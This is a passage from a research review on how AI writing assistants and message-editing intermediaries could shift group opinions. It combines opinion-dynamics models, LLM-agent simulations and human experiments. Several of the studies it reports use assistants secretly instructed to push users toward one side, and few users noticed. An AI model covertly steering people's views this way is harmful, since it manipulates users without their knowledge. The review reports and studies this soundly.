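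*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) ranks people by how much they influence others in the model. When people's stubbornness varies, this ranking differs from one based only on network position. An account with a million stubborn followers may change fewer opinions than a smaller one with persuadable followers. Well-connected people could themselves be more or less stubborn than others, and *Rewiring the Majority* (2026), which studies how changing links can move a population's median opinion, tests both possibilities on a Twitter network. Tsirtsis and colleagues draw stubbornness without regard to a user's position, so their simulation can't show the effect of either.

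No one seems to have independently replicated the study yet, although the researchers have published their code. The closest later work uses different models. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) also has an AI alter information between sender and receiver, but it uses population averages instead of a detailed network. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026) models summaries instead of edits to individual messages. For now, the evidence on measured edits in real networks comes from one simulation, one language model and one way of scoring opinions.

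## Simulations in which language models play the people

In the simulation on real networks, a language model made the AI's edits, but each user was a number updated by a formula. Other researchers have language models play the people as well. They give each copy of a model an opinion on an issue, often with a short description of the person it should play. These copies, called agents, exchange written messages, and after each round the researchers ask the agents for their opinions or infer them from the messages. In most of these simulations, no formula determines how an agent responds to an argument.

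Using language models to play the people is more realistic in one way, because people respond to words and not to numbers. It also adds points where bias can enter. A model can distort an opinion when it expresses that opinion in words, when it interprets someone else's words, and when it decides how far to change its mind. If real people used an AI intermediary, the AI would be responsible for the first two distortions, but the people would still make up their own minds. In most of these simulations, the same model does all three, so the simulated people share the bias under study. If their opinions drift to one side, the messages may have persuaded them, or they may have drifted that way without the messages.

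### Keeping beliefs outside the language model

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, avoid much of this problem by not using the language model for the third step. They store each agent's belief separately, as a probability. When an agent speaks, the program turns this number into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and a language model writes a matching comment of one or two sentences. The same model, in a separate role, reads the comment and estimates how strongly it supports each side. A fixed rule then uses that estimate to update every listener's belief.

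The rule works by counting evidence. An agent starts with κ units of evidence for its starting opinion, and each comment adds one unit, which the rule divides between the two sides according to the estimate. With each new comment, 30% of the evidence from earlier comments fades, but the starting evidence never does. In the long run, the starting opinion keeps this weight:

λ = κ(1 − γ) / [κ(1 − γ) + 1]

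Here γ is the share of older evidence that remains after each new comment, and it is 0.7 in the main experiments. The weight λ is the stubbornness parameter in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, so we can compare these agents with the people in the averaging models. A κ of 0.1 corresponds to a stubbornness of 0.03, a κ of 1 to 0.23, and a κ of 16 to 0.83.

Without fading, even an agent with a κ of 16 would gradually give up its starting opinion. After the 380 comments it hears in a run, its starting evidence would make up only 16/396, or 4%, of the total. When Akbar and colleagues ran one model without fading, the lasting disagreement disappeared. Someone can therefore be very confident at first without being stubborn in the sense that limits an AI's influence.

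The agents discuss whether the fictional town of Aldenvale should expand its railway (1) or keep its roads (0). The researchers invented the town so that the models wouldn't have strong opinions about it. In each run, 20 agents all hear one another for 20 rounds. The researchers repeated each condition five times with each of four models.

### Small misreadings and large drifts

Comparing each speaker's stored belief with the estimate listeners receive measures how the AI transforms opinions. This covers both writing and reading, as if every post passed through an "improve" button and then an "explain" button. The table shows how each model distorts opinions and what happens in two kinds of population, both starting with opinions balanced around 0.50.

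| Model | Distortion | Final average with almost no stubbornness (λ = 0.03) | Fit to undistorted theory with stubborn camps (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | Exaggerates both sides | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Exaggerates both sides | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Exaggerates support for roads only | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shifts every opinion towards roads | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The correlation between what speakers believed and what listeners received was between 0.94 and 0.97 for all four models. A constant shift between the two would not lower this correlation, so communication could still be unfaithful. The Llama agents began evenly balanced but ended up almost unanimously in favour of roads.

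The formula for λ shows that this takes little distortion. A stubbornness of 0.03 pulls a population at 0.15 back towards 0.50 so weakly that misreading each message by about 0.01 is enough to keep it at 0.15. The Llama agents' stubbornness allows an average no lower than about 0.015, so they went roughly as far as they could.

The drift towards roads doesn't look like the left-wing lean in many of the audit results, since support for public transport is usually associated with the left. Akbar and colleagues attribute the drift to how the models express and interpret opinions, not to the models' views on transport. They can't tell whether writing or reading the opinions causes the drift, because the same model did both.

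The final average of 0.50 doesn't show that gpt-5.4 is a neutral intermediary, because the result also depends on the balanced start. Exaggerating both sides equally cancels out when opinions are balanced around 0.50, but in a population that leans against, like the test case, it would push the average further down.

In the second kind of population, stubborn camps (λ = 0.83) hold the extremes and more flexible agents (λ = 0.23) start between them. Disagreement persists, and the final beliefs are close to what the Friedkin-Johnsen rule predicts without any distortion. The averaging theory predicts this because the ceiling on the amplification factor falls from 33 at a stubbornness of 0.03 to 3.3 at 0.23 and 0.2 at 0.83.

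The fit is less reassuring than it looks, because R² measures how much of the variation between agents the theory explains, and most of that variation is the gap between the camps. If the Llama agents' beliefs were as spread out as those of the gpt-5.4-mini agents, the theory could miss a shift of 0.06 in everyone's belief and still have an R² of 0.93. That shift is larger than the long-run shift of 0.038 in the test case at a stubbornness of 0.3. The two populations are also extreme cases, and people may well fall between them.

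Akbar and colleagues also estimated each agent's κ from its behaviour. They always got the order right but usually underestimated the values. A κ of 1 came out as 0.3 to 0.5, which would lower the apparent stubbornness from 0.23 to around 0.1. Distorted messages made listeners look easier to sway than they were, and anyone who estimates people's stubbornness from AI-edited conversations could underestimate it in the same way.

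The study covers one topic, uses small populations and makes no comparison with people. I still think it is the most informative simulation of this kind for understanding AI intermediaries, because the language model handles only the messages.

### Biased agents among Llama agents

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, use the language model itself to update each agent's opinion. They had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss four policies for ten rounds and rate their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Up to ten of the agents stayed at 2 throughout. The others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one step per round. In each round, every agent saw everyone else's opinion and reasons. The researchers ran each setting 15 times and compared the results with those of a population simulated with the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

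The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved on average. The column for a stubbornness of 0.05 is a new calculation. Dividing the shifts by four converts them to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Biased agents | Friedkin-Johnsen, λ = 0.5 | Friedkin-Johnsen, λ = 0.05 | Llama: AI safety regulation | Llama: vaccine mandates | Llama: stricter immigration policy | Llama: climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
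| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that exchanging language makes a minority more influential than classical models predict. But they chose a stubbornness of 0.5 for the classical model. At 0.05, the same formula gives nearly the same shifts as Llama on AI safety regulation when six or ten agents are biased, and a larger shift when two are. The comparison shows that Llama agents are easier to move than simulated people with a stubbornness of 0.5, but that may not be because of language.

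On vaccine mandates, the agents moved by 0.66 towards support when none of them were biased. Adding two biased agents moved them by a further 0.35, so the model's own drift was almost twice the effect of the first two biased agents. Berjawi and colleagues discuss this case, but the drifts on immigration and climate were even larger. They note that their biased agents always pushed in the direction the model already tended to drift, and suggest repeating the experiment with biased agents at −2.

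They also measured how similar the ordinary agents' reasons were to those of the biased agents. Similarity rose with the number of biased agents, even where opinions had moved only moderately. The researchers infer that such a population can sound more united than it is. This is plausible, but text similarity and opinion are measured on different scales, so it's hard to say which converged further.

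### Persuasion, prior opinion and a habit of agreeing

The Llama agents drifted towards both vaccine mandates and stricter immigration policy, an odd combination if the cause was a political lean. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, suggest another explanation, which is that agents tend to agree with whatever they read. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds, and measured opinions with both the statement and its negation. An agent with a real view should reverse its answer when the statement is negated, rather than agree with both versions.

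They used a statistical model to divide each change of opinion into the influence of the other agent, a pull towards the language model's default opinion on the topic, a tendency to agree, and a pull towards whatever the first speaker said. The pull towards the default opinion explained the most for all six language models. This default was often close to the answer the model gave with no assigned opinion or discussion. For Llama 3.1, the tendency to agree was about as strong as the influence of the other agent. If Llama 3.2 is similar, this tendency may explain part of the drift on vaccine mandates.

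With the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the other agent tended to influence an agent's opinion more than the model's default opinion did. That seems more like a real conversation, but agents running on these models also changed their opinions least. Brockers and colleagues point out that persuasion was relatively important partly because the biases were small, and that this doesn't mean the agents were especially persuadable.

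### Generative AI as an "invisible hand"

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) adds an AI adviser to groups of simulated people. Three language models play both the people and the adviser. Each person rates a controversial statement on a five-point scale and gives a reason. In every round, they exchange ratings and reasons with another person and, in most conditions, with the adviser. They remember only their last four exchanges. The simulation covers 50,000 group discussions of 50 statements.

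The researchers told the adviser to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it either no information about the user, the user's latest answer, or a profile with details such as religion. Some groups had seven people with varied contacts, and others had four similar people. The outcome is the average absolute difference between the final ratings with and without the adviser.

In the varied groups, a neutral adviser without user information changed the average rating by 0.07 points, and one told to disagree changed it by 0.12. When the disagreeing adviser had a profile of the user, it changed the rating by 0.21. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these changes range from about 0.02 to 0.05. Knowing only the user's latest answer didn't make the disagreeing adviser more influential. Profiles also made agreeing advisers more influential, though less than disagreeing ones.

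The neutral adviser had more effect in groups of similar people, where it changed ratings by 0.12. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another towards extremes and that the adviser draws them back. A linear transformation with a neutral point of 0.5 would have the same effect. They propose that regulators could require a "be neutral" instruction to counteract extremism, but acknowledge that it could also reduce the diversity of views.

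They present their conclusions as hypotheses to test on people, because language models can flatten differences between social groups and may respond to influence differently from humans. They also stress that their measure captures the size of a change but not its direction, so an adviser that moved half the statements up and half down would score the same as one that moved them all up.

Another drawback of an absolute difference is that random variation alone makes it positive. Two sets of discussions without any adviser would differ slightly, and the paper doesn't report by how much. The groups of similar people were smaller, so their averages were probably noisier, which might explain part of the neutral adviser's larger effect. The differences between types of adviser within the same kind of group are more convincing.

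### Fitting classical rules to the agents

Language-model agents should at least change their opinions in a similar way to people if they are to tell us anything about human populations. One test is to fit the classical rules to their discussions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using agents where long-term data on human opinions are scarce. In its experiments, groups of five agents discussed an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule described most of the discussions fairly well.

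The fitted stubbornness ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. In the test case, these values give long-run shifts of 0.29 and 0.07. Two researchers who simulated the same population with different language models could therefore get estimates of a biased AI's effect that differ by a factor of about four.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted eight opinion dynamics rules to the results. Adding stubbornness to the DeGroot rule hardly improved its predictions. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, the same for every agent, reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

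The improved rule has the same form as the averaging model with an AI as an invisible neighbour. No AI edited the messages in these simulations, and the invisible neighbour was instead a shared opinion built into every agent. Its weight in each update was between 0.17 and 0.37, while the weight of the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. When final opinions are traced back to their sources, as in the averaging models, the shared opinion supplies at least 88% of every agent's final opinion. By comparison, the AI in the test case supplies 8.5% at a stubbornness of 0.3.

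In a simulation, the built-in bias of such agents could easily mask the effect of an AI intermediary. With the weights that Probine and colleagues fitted to Qwen3 agents on climate change, an AI that moved messages 4% of the way to its neutral point would supply only 2% of the final opinion. If we remove the agents' bias and keep the other weights in proportion, the AI would supply 50%.

The researchers caution that the fitted pull may also reflect their prompts and how they scored opinions. They repeatedly reminded the agents of their assigned opinions, but the fitted weights barely reflected this. They advise against using language models as substitutes for people without independent validation.

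Even the kind of rule that fits best seems to depend on the language model. Under the classical DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules, nobody's opinion can leave the range of the group's starting opinions. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases, and confidence in the correct answer often rose above where any agent had started. For Llama 3.1, a rule that gives each agent a hidden opinion of its own explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed in new runs, compared with about 5% for the classical rules. For gpt-oss-20b, the same rule did worse than predicting the average change.

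### Does the choice of model determine the result?

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) runs the same discussion of electric-car subsidies with six language models. Each group had ten agents, whose opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 started with a standard deviation of 0.47. After 20 rounds, the standard deviation was 0.08 with claude-sonnet-4-5 and 0.36 with claude-sonnet-5. Changing only the model version therefore affected whether the simulated population appeared to reach consensus or stay divided.

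They also surveyed agents repeatedly without letting them discuss anything. Among agents played by claude-opus-5, the standard deviation of opinions fell to 0.14, almost the same as the 0.16 after a discussion. Without this control, the convergence would have looked like social influence. Among gpt-4.1 agents, the standard deviation rose to 0.60 when they were alone, so discussion kept their opinions closer together. Discussion did affect claude-opus-5 agents with strongly committed personas. All of them stayed on their assigned side when alone, but only 60% did after hearing the others.

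Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after someone has replaced all its parts. Llama agents mostly moved towards agreeing that it does, while Gemma agents stayed split almost exactly as they began. When the researchers told each agent how its neighbours' opinions were distributed, many Gemma agents changed sides too, at least in networks where the two camps mixed.

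Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, compared simulated discussions directly with human ones. They recorded the discussions of 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Participants gave a private opinion on one of 107 topics, wrote public posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then gave their private opinion again. The researchers also created a "digital twin" of each participant, an agent with that person's demographic details, starting opinion, reasons and first post, and had the twins continue the discussion by themselves.

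Groups of twins converged more strongly than the people they were imitating. Training three of the models on the human conversations reduced the gap, including on topics that weren't in the training data, but Chuang and colleagues still found differences in how opinions changed.

If agents converge too easily because they are less stubborn than people, a simulation will exaggerate the long-run effect of a biased intermediary. If they converge because they share a default opinion, it may understate the effect, as in the calculation for Qwen3. To estimate the effect accurately, agents would therefore have to respond to a slightly altered message as people do, as well as converge as much as human groups do. Testing their responses requires experiments in which people receive such messages.

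## Experiments with people who exchange AI-assisted messages

An AI's lean can shift a group's average opinion only if it gets into people's messages, changes what readers think, and those readers then influence others. It might also change the writer's own mind, which the averaging models leave out. Most experiments test one of these steps at a time, and many use an AI with a much stronger lean than the AIs in the editing audit.

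### What writers say and what they then believe

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

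Independent judges then labelled every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, each assistant shifted the average post by about 0.145, with a 95% interval from 0.125 to 0.165. The effect was largest among the fastest writers, so some people probably accepted suggestions in order to finish quickly, but the shift was still about 0.10 for posts that took four to six minutes.

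The assistants also changed people's stated opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants moved opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, less than half their effect on the writing (0.5). Few people noticed the bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

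The researchers deliberately made the assistant's bias strong, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. They asked people about their original opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already affected the answers, so they couldn't track how each person's opinion changed.

A team that includes Jakesch has since dealt with the missing baseline. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two of the team's experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant had more effect than a list of the same arguments. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words. This group was self-selected, but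 people who reject suggestions in favour of testing are presumably more sceptical of testing to begin with, which should have worked against this result.

In the other experiment, the team measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's didn't change. Dolan gives no margins of error for either experiment, and the team measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade within days.

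*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 co-writing sessions, describes writers who take an idea from a suggestion and then develop it themselves. This may explain why people can change their minds while feeling in control.

In the averaging models, adopters know their own opinions directly, so the AI changes only what other people hear. The experiment on social media suggests that writers' opinions might also shift by roughly 40% of the bias in their own messages, although this compares two different scales. This would add more to the AI's effect for people who give more attention to their own opinions. For someone like Ana in the first section, who gives half her attention to her own opinion, it would make the push in each round 40% stronger. For people who give their own opinions almost no attention, it would make hardly any difference. The long-run effect could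 be much larger if writing changes the opinion that people keep returning to, because their stubbornness would then preserve the shift instead of limiting it.

### How readers see AI-assisted writers

The editing audit couldn't show which edits real authors would accept. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured both this and how readers perceived the accepted text. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions from a balanced set of 100. For each, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writers edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

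Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. They had already written their own version, so they weren't choosing the AI's just to save effort. However, people might be more careful with a post under their own name.

The researchers showed the paragraphs to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI, and the readers rated how the writers came across. The main analysis excludes the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, but including them doesn't change the overall results. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed friendlier and less angry. The three models distorted impressions by similar amounts and nearly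 always in the same direction.

Distortion was smaller when the writer gave the AI more input. Across 20 rating scales, it averaged 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating of agreement, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. Weak writing also changed more than strong writing. Writers who seemed unconfident at first gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained about 3.

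A shift towards the extremes isn't the same as a shift towards one side, and this study's main measure doesn't show which side benefits. In terms of the models, the AI exaggerates opinions instead of pulling them towards a neutral point. As in the railway simulations, that can still move the average when one side is larger. If an AI in the test case moved messages from 0.25 to 0.23 and from 0.75 to 0.77, the average would fall from 0.45 to about 0.44 at a stubbornness of 0.3. (These shifts are only for illustration, because we can't convert a rating of how extreme someone seems into a position on an issue.)

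*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found a similar combination on Reddit, where political comments became more slanted but more civil after the release of ChatGPT. The study is observational, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

### What readers come to believe

To see whether the accepted text was more persuasive, Röttger and colleagues had another 7,996 readers rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's side than paragraphs people had written themselves. The AI-assisted paragraphs had no detectable advantage where the AI had distorted impressions of the writer only a little, but a 2.9-point advantage where it had distorted them a lot.

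The researchers suggest that the distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. That is plausible, but the AI distorted weak writing most, so the highly distorted paragraphs may have done better partly because the human paragraphs were worse. Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more and, in a game with real money, gave them an extra 1.6 pence out of 20.

This experiment shows that AI-assisted messages can change readers' minds, but the extra persuasion helps whichever side the writer is on. In the averaging models, this would be closer to giving people who use the AI larger influence weights than to adding a directional bias. The two effects might cancel in the average if both sides used the AI equally, but if supporters used it more than opponents, it could shift the average without altering any message's position.

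### Whether warnings help

Warning writers about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Dolan reports that in the experiment with four political topics, neither a warning before the task nor a debriefing afterwards reduced the shift in people's opinions. Röttger and colleagues showed a new sample of 669 writers pop-up notices, some of which said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

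The researchers had more success changing the AI, though not with simple instructions. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase in apparent extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When they had the model produce several versions and used a trained scoring system to pick the one predicted to distort the stance least, the increase fell to 3.4 points. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text also fell, from 59% to 49%. People like seeming more confident, but the wording that achieves this often also makes them seem more extreme, which they dislike. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

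Warnings can make an AI less persuasive when people know they are talking to one. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try, over three rounds of conversation, to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% interval 16% to 40%). A warning about bias in general had less effect.

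People who had received the party warning argued back more in the chat, but people reading a friend's AI-edited post can't argue with the AI. Even in the chat, 72% of the persuasive effect remained after the warning. None of these experiments warned people about bias in AI-edited messages from someone they knew, so it remains uncertain how far readers can discount the AI's contribution.

### Who talks to whom

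In group discussions, AI suggestions can change who talks to whom even when few people change their opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, by Huq, Claggett and Shirado, reports a preregistered experiment with 557 people in 60 online sessions. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four, over four three-minute rounds. After every round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

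The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of three conditions. In the first, people wrote without help. In the second, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the person's own stance, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the third, the relational condition, GPT-4o also used the other members' stances, with instructions to seek common ground and keep a cooperative tone. People could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

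The main outcome was segregation, a correlation from −1 to 1 that is higher when people share groups with those who agree with them. In the table, brackets contain 95% intervals, and the changes per round are relative to sessions without assistance.

| | No assistance | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 187 | 182 | 188 |
| Share of messages that were AI-generated | – | 45% | 37% |
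| Change in segregation per round | – | −0.010 (−0.049 to 0.029) | −0.056 (−0.095 to −0.017) |
| Change in the distance between groups' opinions per round | – | 0.184 (0.058 to 0.310) | −0.060 (−0.186 to 0.066) |

Relational suggestions reduced segregation, while individual ones had no clear effect on segregation but moved the groups' opinions further apart. In all three conditions, about a third of people changed groups after each round, so the AI affected where people went but not how often they moved. The researchers link the lower segregation to friendlier conversation in mixed groups, though they didn't manipulate friendliness separately.

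Another 20 sessions with 154 people later brought the total to 711 participants. These people saw an on-screen reminder to acknowledge others and find common ground, but got no suggested messages. The reminder made messages slightly more positive but didn't reduce segregation. This comparison is less reliable than the others because these sessions ran nearly a year after the main experiment.

Only 6.4% of the 711 people changed their stance at any point, so the experiment provides little evidence about average opinion. People didn't have to update their stance after each round, and the discussions lasted only twelve minutes, so the experiment may have missed some small or delayed changes. Who meets whom doesn't affect the average shift in the simplest linear models, but it could matter a great deal in models with a confidence bound.

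In the experiment, AI suggestions were always available, and people sent 96% of the ones they used without changing a word. People who relied more on the AI also sent more messages, so counting the people who used the AI would understate how much of the conversation came from it.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tracked opinions through group discussions, but used AI only beforehand, to help people reflect on the issue. The direction of opinion change didn't differ between these groups, groups that prepared without AI and a control group, so the AI doesn't appear to have pushed opinions to one side. The gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed most after AI-guided reflection, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control group.

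### A network of people and AI agents

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements around a grid of 25 positions for eight rounds. The statements were about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, and slightly more were affirmative than negative at the start. At each position, a participant saw statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would probably agree with and reworded it. A new participant took over the position in the next round. The researchers compared a network of people, networks of Grok agents and a network with equal numbers of both.

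Polarisation was measured as the variance of the statements, scored −1 for no, 0 for neutral and 1 for yes. It started close to 1 and fell to 0.45 with people only, to 0.36 on average with agents only, and to 0.20 in the mixed network. Statements scored as no disappeared from the mixed network.

This study is a pilot, and the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran the comparable agent-only network 21 times, and the interval they report for its average (0.22 to 0.49) implies that single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The gap of 0.25 between one human run and one mixed run could easily be due to chance. The researchers also asked participants what a group would agree with, not what they themselves believed, and nobody took part long enough to change their mind over several rounds. The agents had no deliberate lean, so the result can't show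 how one would spread.

### When the bias doesn't get through

An AI's ordinary political lean may influence people less than the strong biases tested in many experiments. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), conversations with deliberately partisan models moved people's opinions regardless of their prior beliefs. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position. When the same models talked without steering, the researchers detected no persuasive effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful.

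The editing audit measured the lean that models have by default, whereas the models in the writing-assistant experiments had instructions to take a side. A default lean might have more influence when a model edits someone's message than when it chats with them.

AI can also alter messages between people without changing their opinions. Huq and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), in which an AI suggested more polite and validating versions of people's political messages. The suggestions improved partners' ratings of the conversation but didn't systematically change anyone's policy positions. They targeted tone, so we can't tell from this experiment what would have happened if they had also favoured one side.

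People's own tendencies can also outweigh a model's suggestions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, describes the evidence on whether AI passes bias to the people who write with it as mixed. It cites a study by Baumler and Daumé III in which people continued to write stereotypical stories even when the model suggested single words that went against the stereotype.

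*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether AI errors had spread to human forecasts outside the laboratory, on the prediction platform Metaculus. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made very similar errors on 568 questions, with an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes answer. If forecasters had started to rely on AI, their predictions should have moved towards these shared errors.

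Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After allowing for the tendency of forecasts to approach the truth, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. That interval is consistent with both no influence and the test case's pull of 4%. Spiro calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

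Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to them. The comparison covers only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, but it uses forecasts from later models, such as GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted at the time. The results are somewhat reassuring about expert forecasters in early 2023, but not about ordinary users of today's writing tools.

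### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have put a constant directional bias into people's messages over several rounds and measured the group's average opinion. The amplification factor depends on this step, which Tsirtsis and colleagues have only simulated. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, points out in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. But those experiments measured individual writers, so they don't show whether discussion would enlarge or undo the shift.

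Related evidence covers only parts of the process. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, each person made 300 judgements of whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. This shows that people can keep deferring to a biased AI, but the participants were making perceptual judgements and didn't discuss them with one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups whose members expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, but this is a correlation, and no AI had altered what people said.

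A direct test would have fixed groups discuss one issue in writing for about five rounds, with an AI editing every message before the others read it. Each group would be randomly assigned an AI that favours one side, one that favours the other side equally strongly, or one that polishes the writing without favouring either. The neutral AI would make it possible to separate the effect of the lean from that of more persuasive prose. Participants would report their opinions privately before the discussion, after each round and a few weeks later.

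Separate readers would rate the opening messages with and without the AI's edits, using the same scale as the participants' opinions. The average difference would give the one-off bias, which could then be used to estimate the amplification factor. Comparing an issue people have had views on for years with one that is new to them would show how much the result depends on stubbornness.

We can use the test case to estimate how many groups this would take. At a stubbornness of 0.3, a 4% pull towards 0.9 raises the average opinion by 0.033 in five rounds, and an equal pull towards 0 lowers it by the same amount. Suppose the change in a group's average also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 36 groups per direction would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two pulls' effects. Showing that the shift exceeds the one-off bias, and so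 that discussion amplified it, would take about 170 groups per direction. With five people per group, that is about 1,700 participants, far fewer than the number of readers Röttger and colleagues recruited.

The harder problem may be ethical. Researchers usually explain a deception afterwards and expect that to end its effects, but debriefing didn't reverse the shift in participants' opinions in the autocomplete experiment. An experiment on an invented local issue, like the railway in the fictional town of Aldenvale, would be safer than one on abortion or an election. But people are less attached to their opinions on an invented issue, so the result might overstate the effect on issues they care about.

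## Tests of the update rules against human behaviour

Until someone measures the amplification factor directly, we have to infer it from how people influence one another without an AI. Researchers have studied that influence in laboratories for decades, mostly with small groups. What we infer depends on which update rule people follow and how strongly they hold to their starting opinions.

### Stubbornness in small groups

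Much of the human evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen rule comes from its inventors and their co-authors. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, tested it on groups of two, three and four people. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, ran a longer experiment with 30 groups of four undergraduates. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas, each a choice between a safe option and a riskier one with a higher payoff. A student's opinion on a dilemma was the lowest level of confidence, from 0 to 100, at which they would take the risk.

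The students recorded their opinions privately, discussed the dilemma until their opinions settled, and gave their final opinions. Each student then divided 100 points between themselves and the others according to how much each person had influenced their view. The researchers used these points as the influence weights and set each student's stubbornness, λ, equal to the share that student kept, which averaged 0.64.

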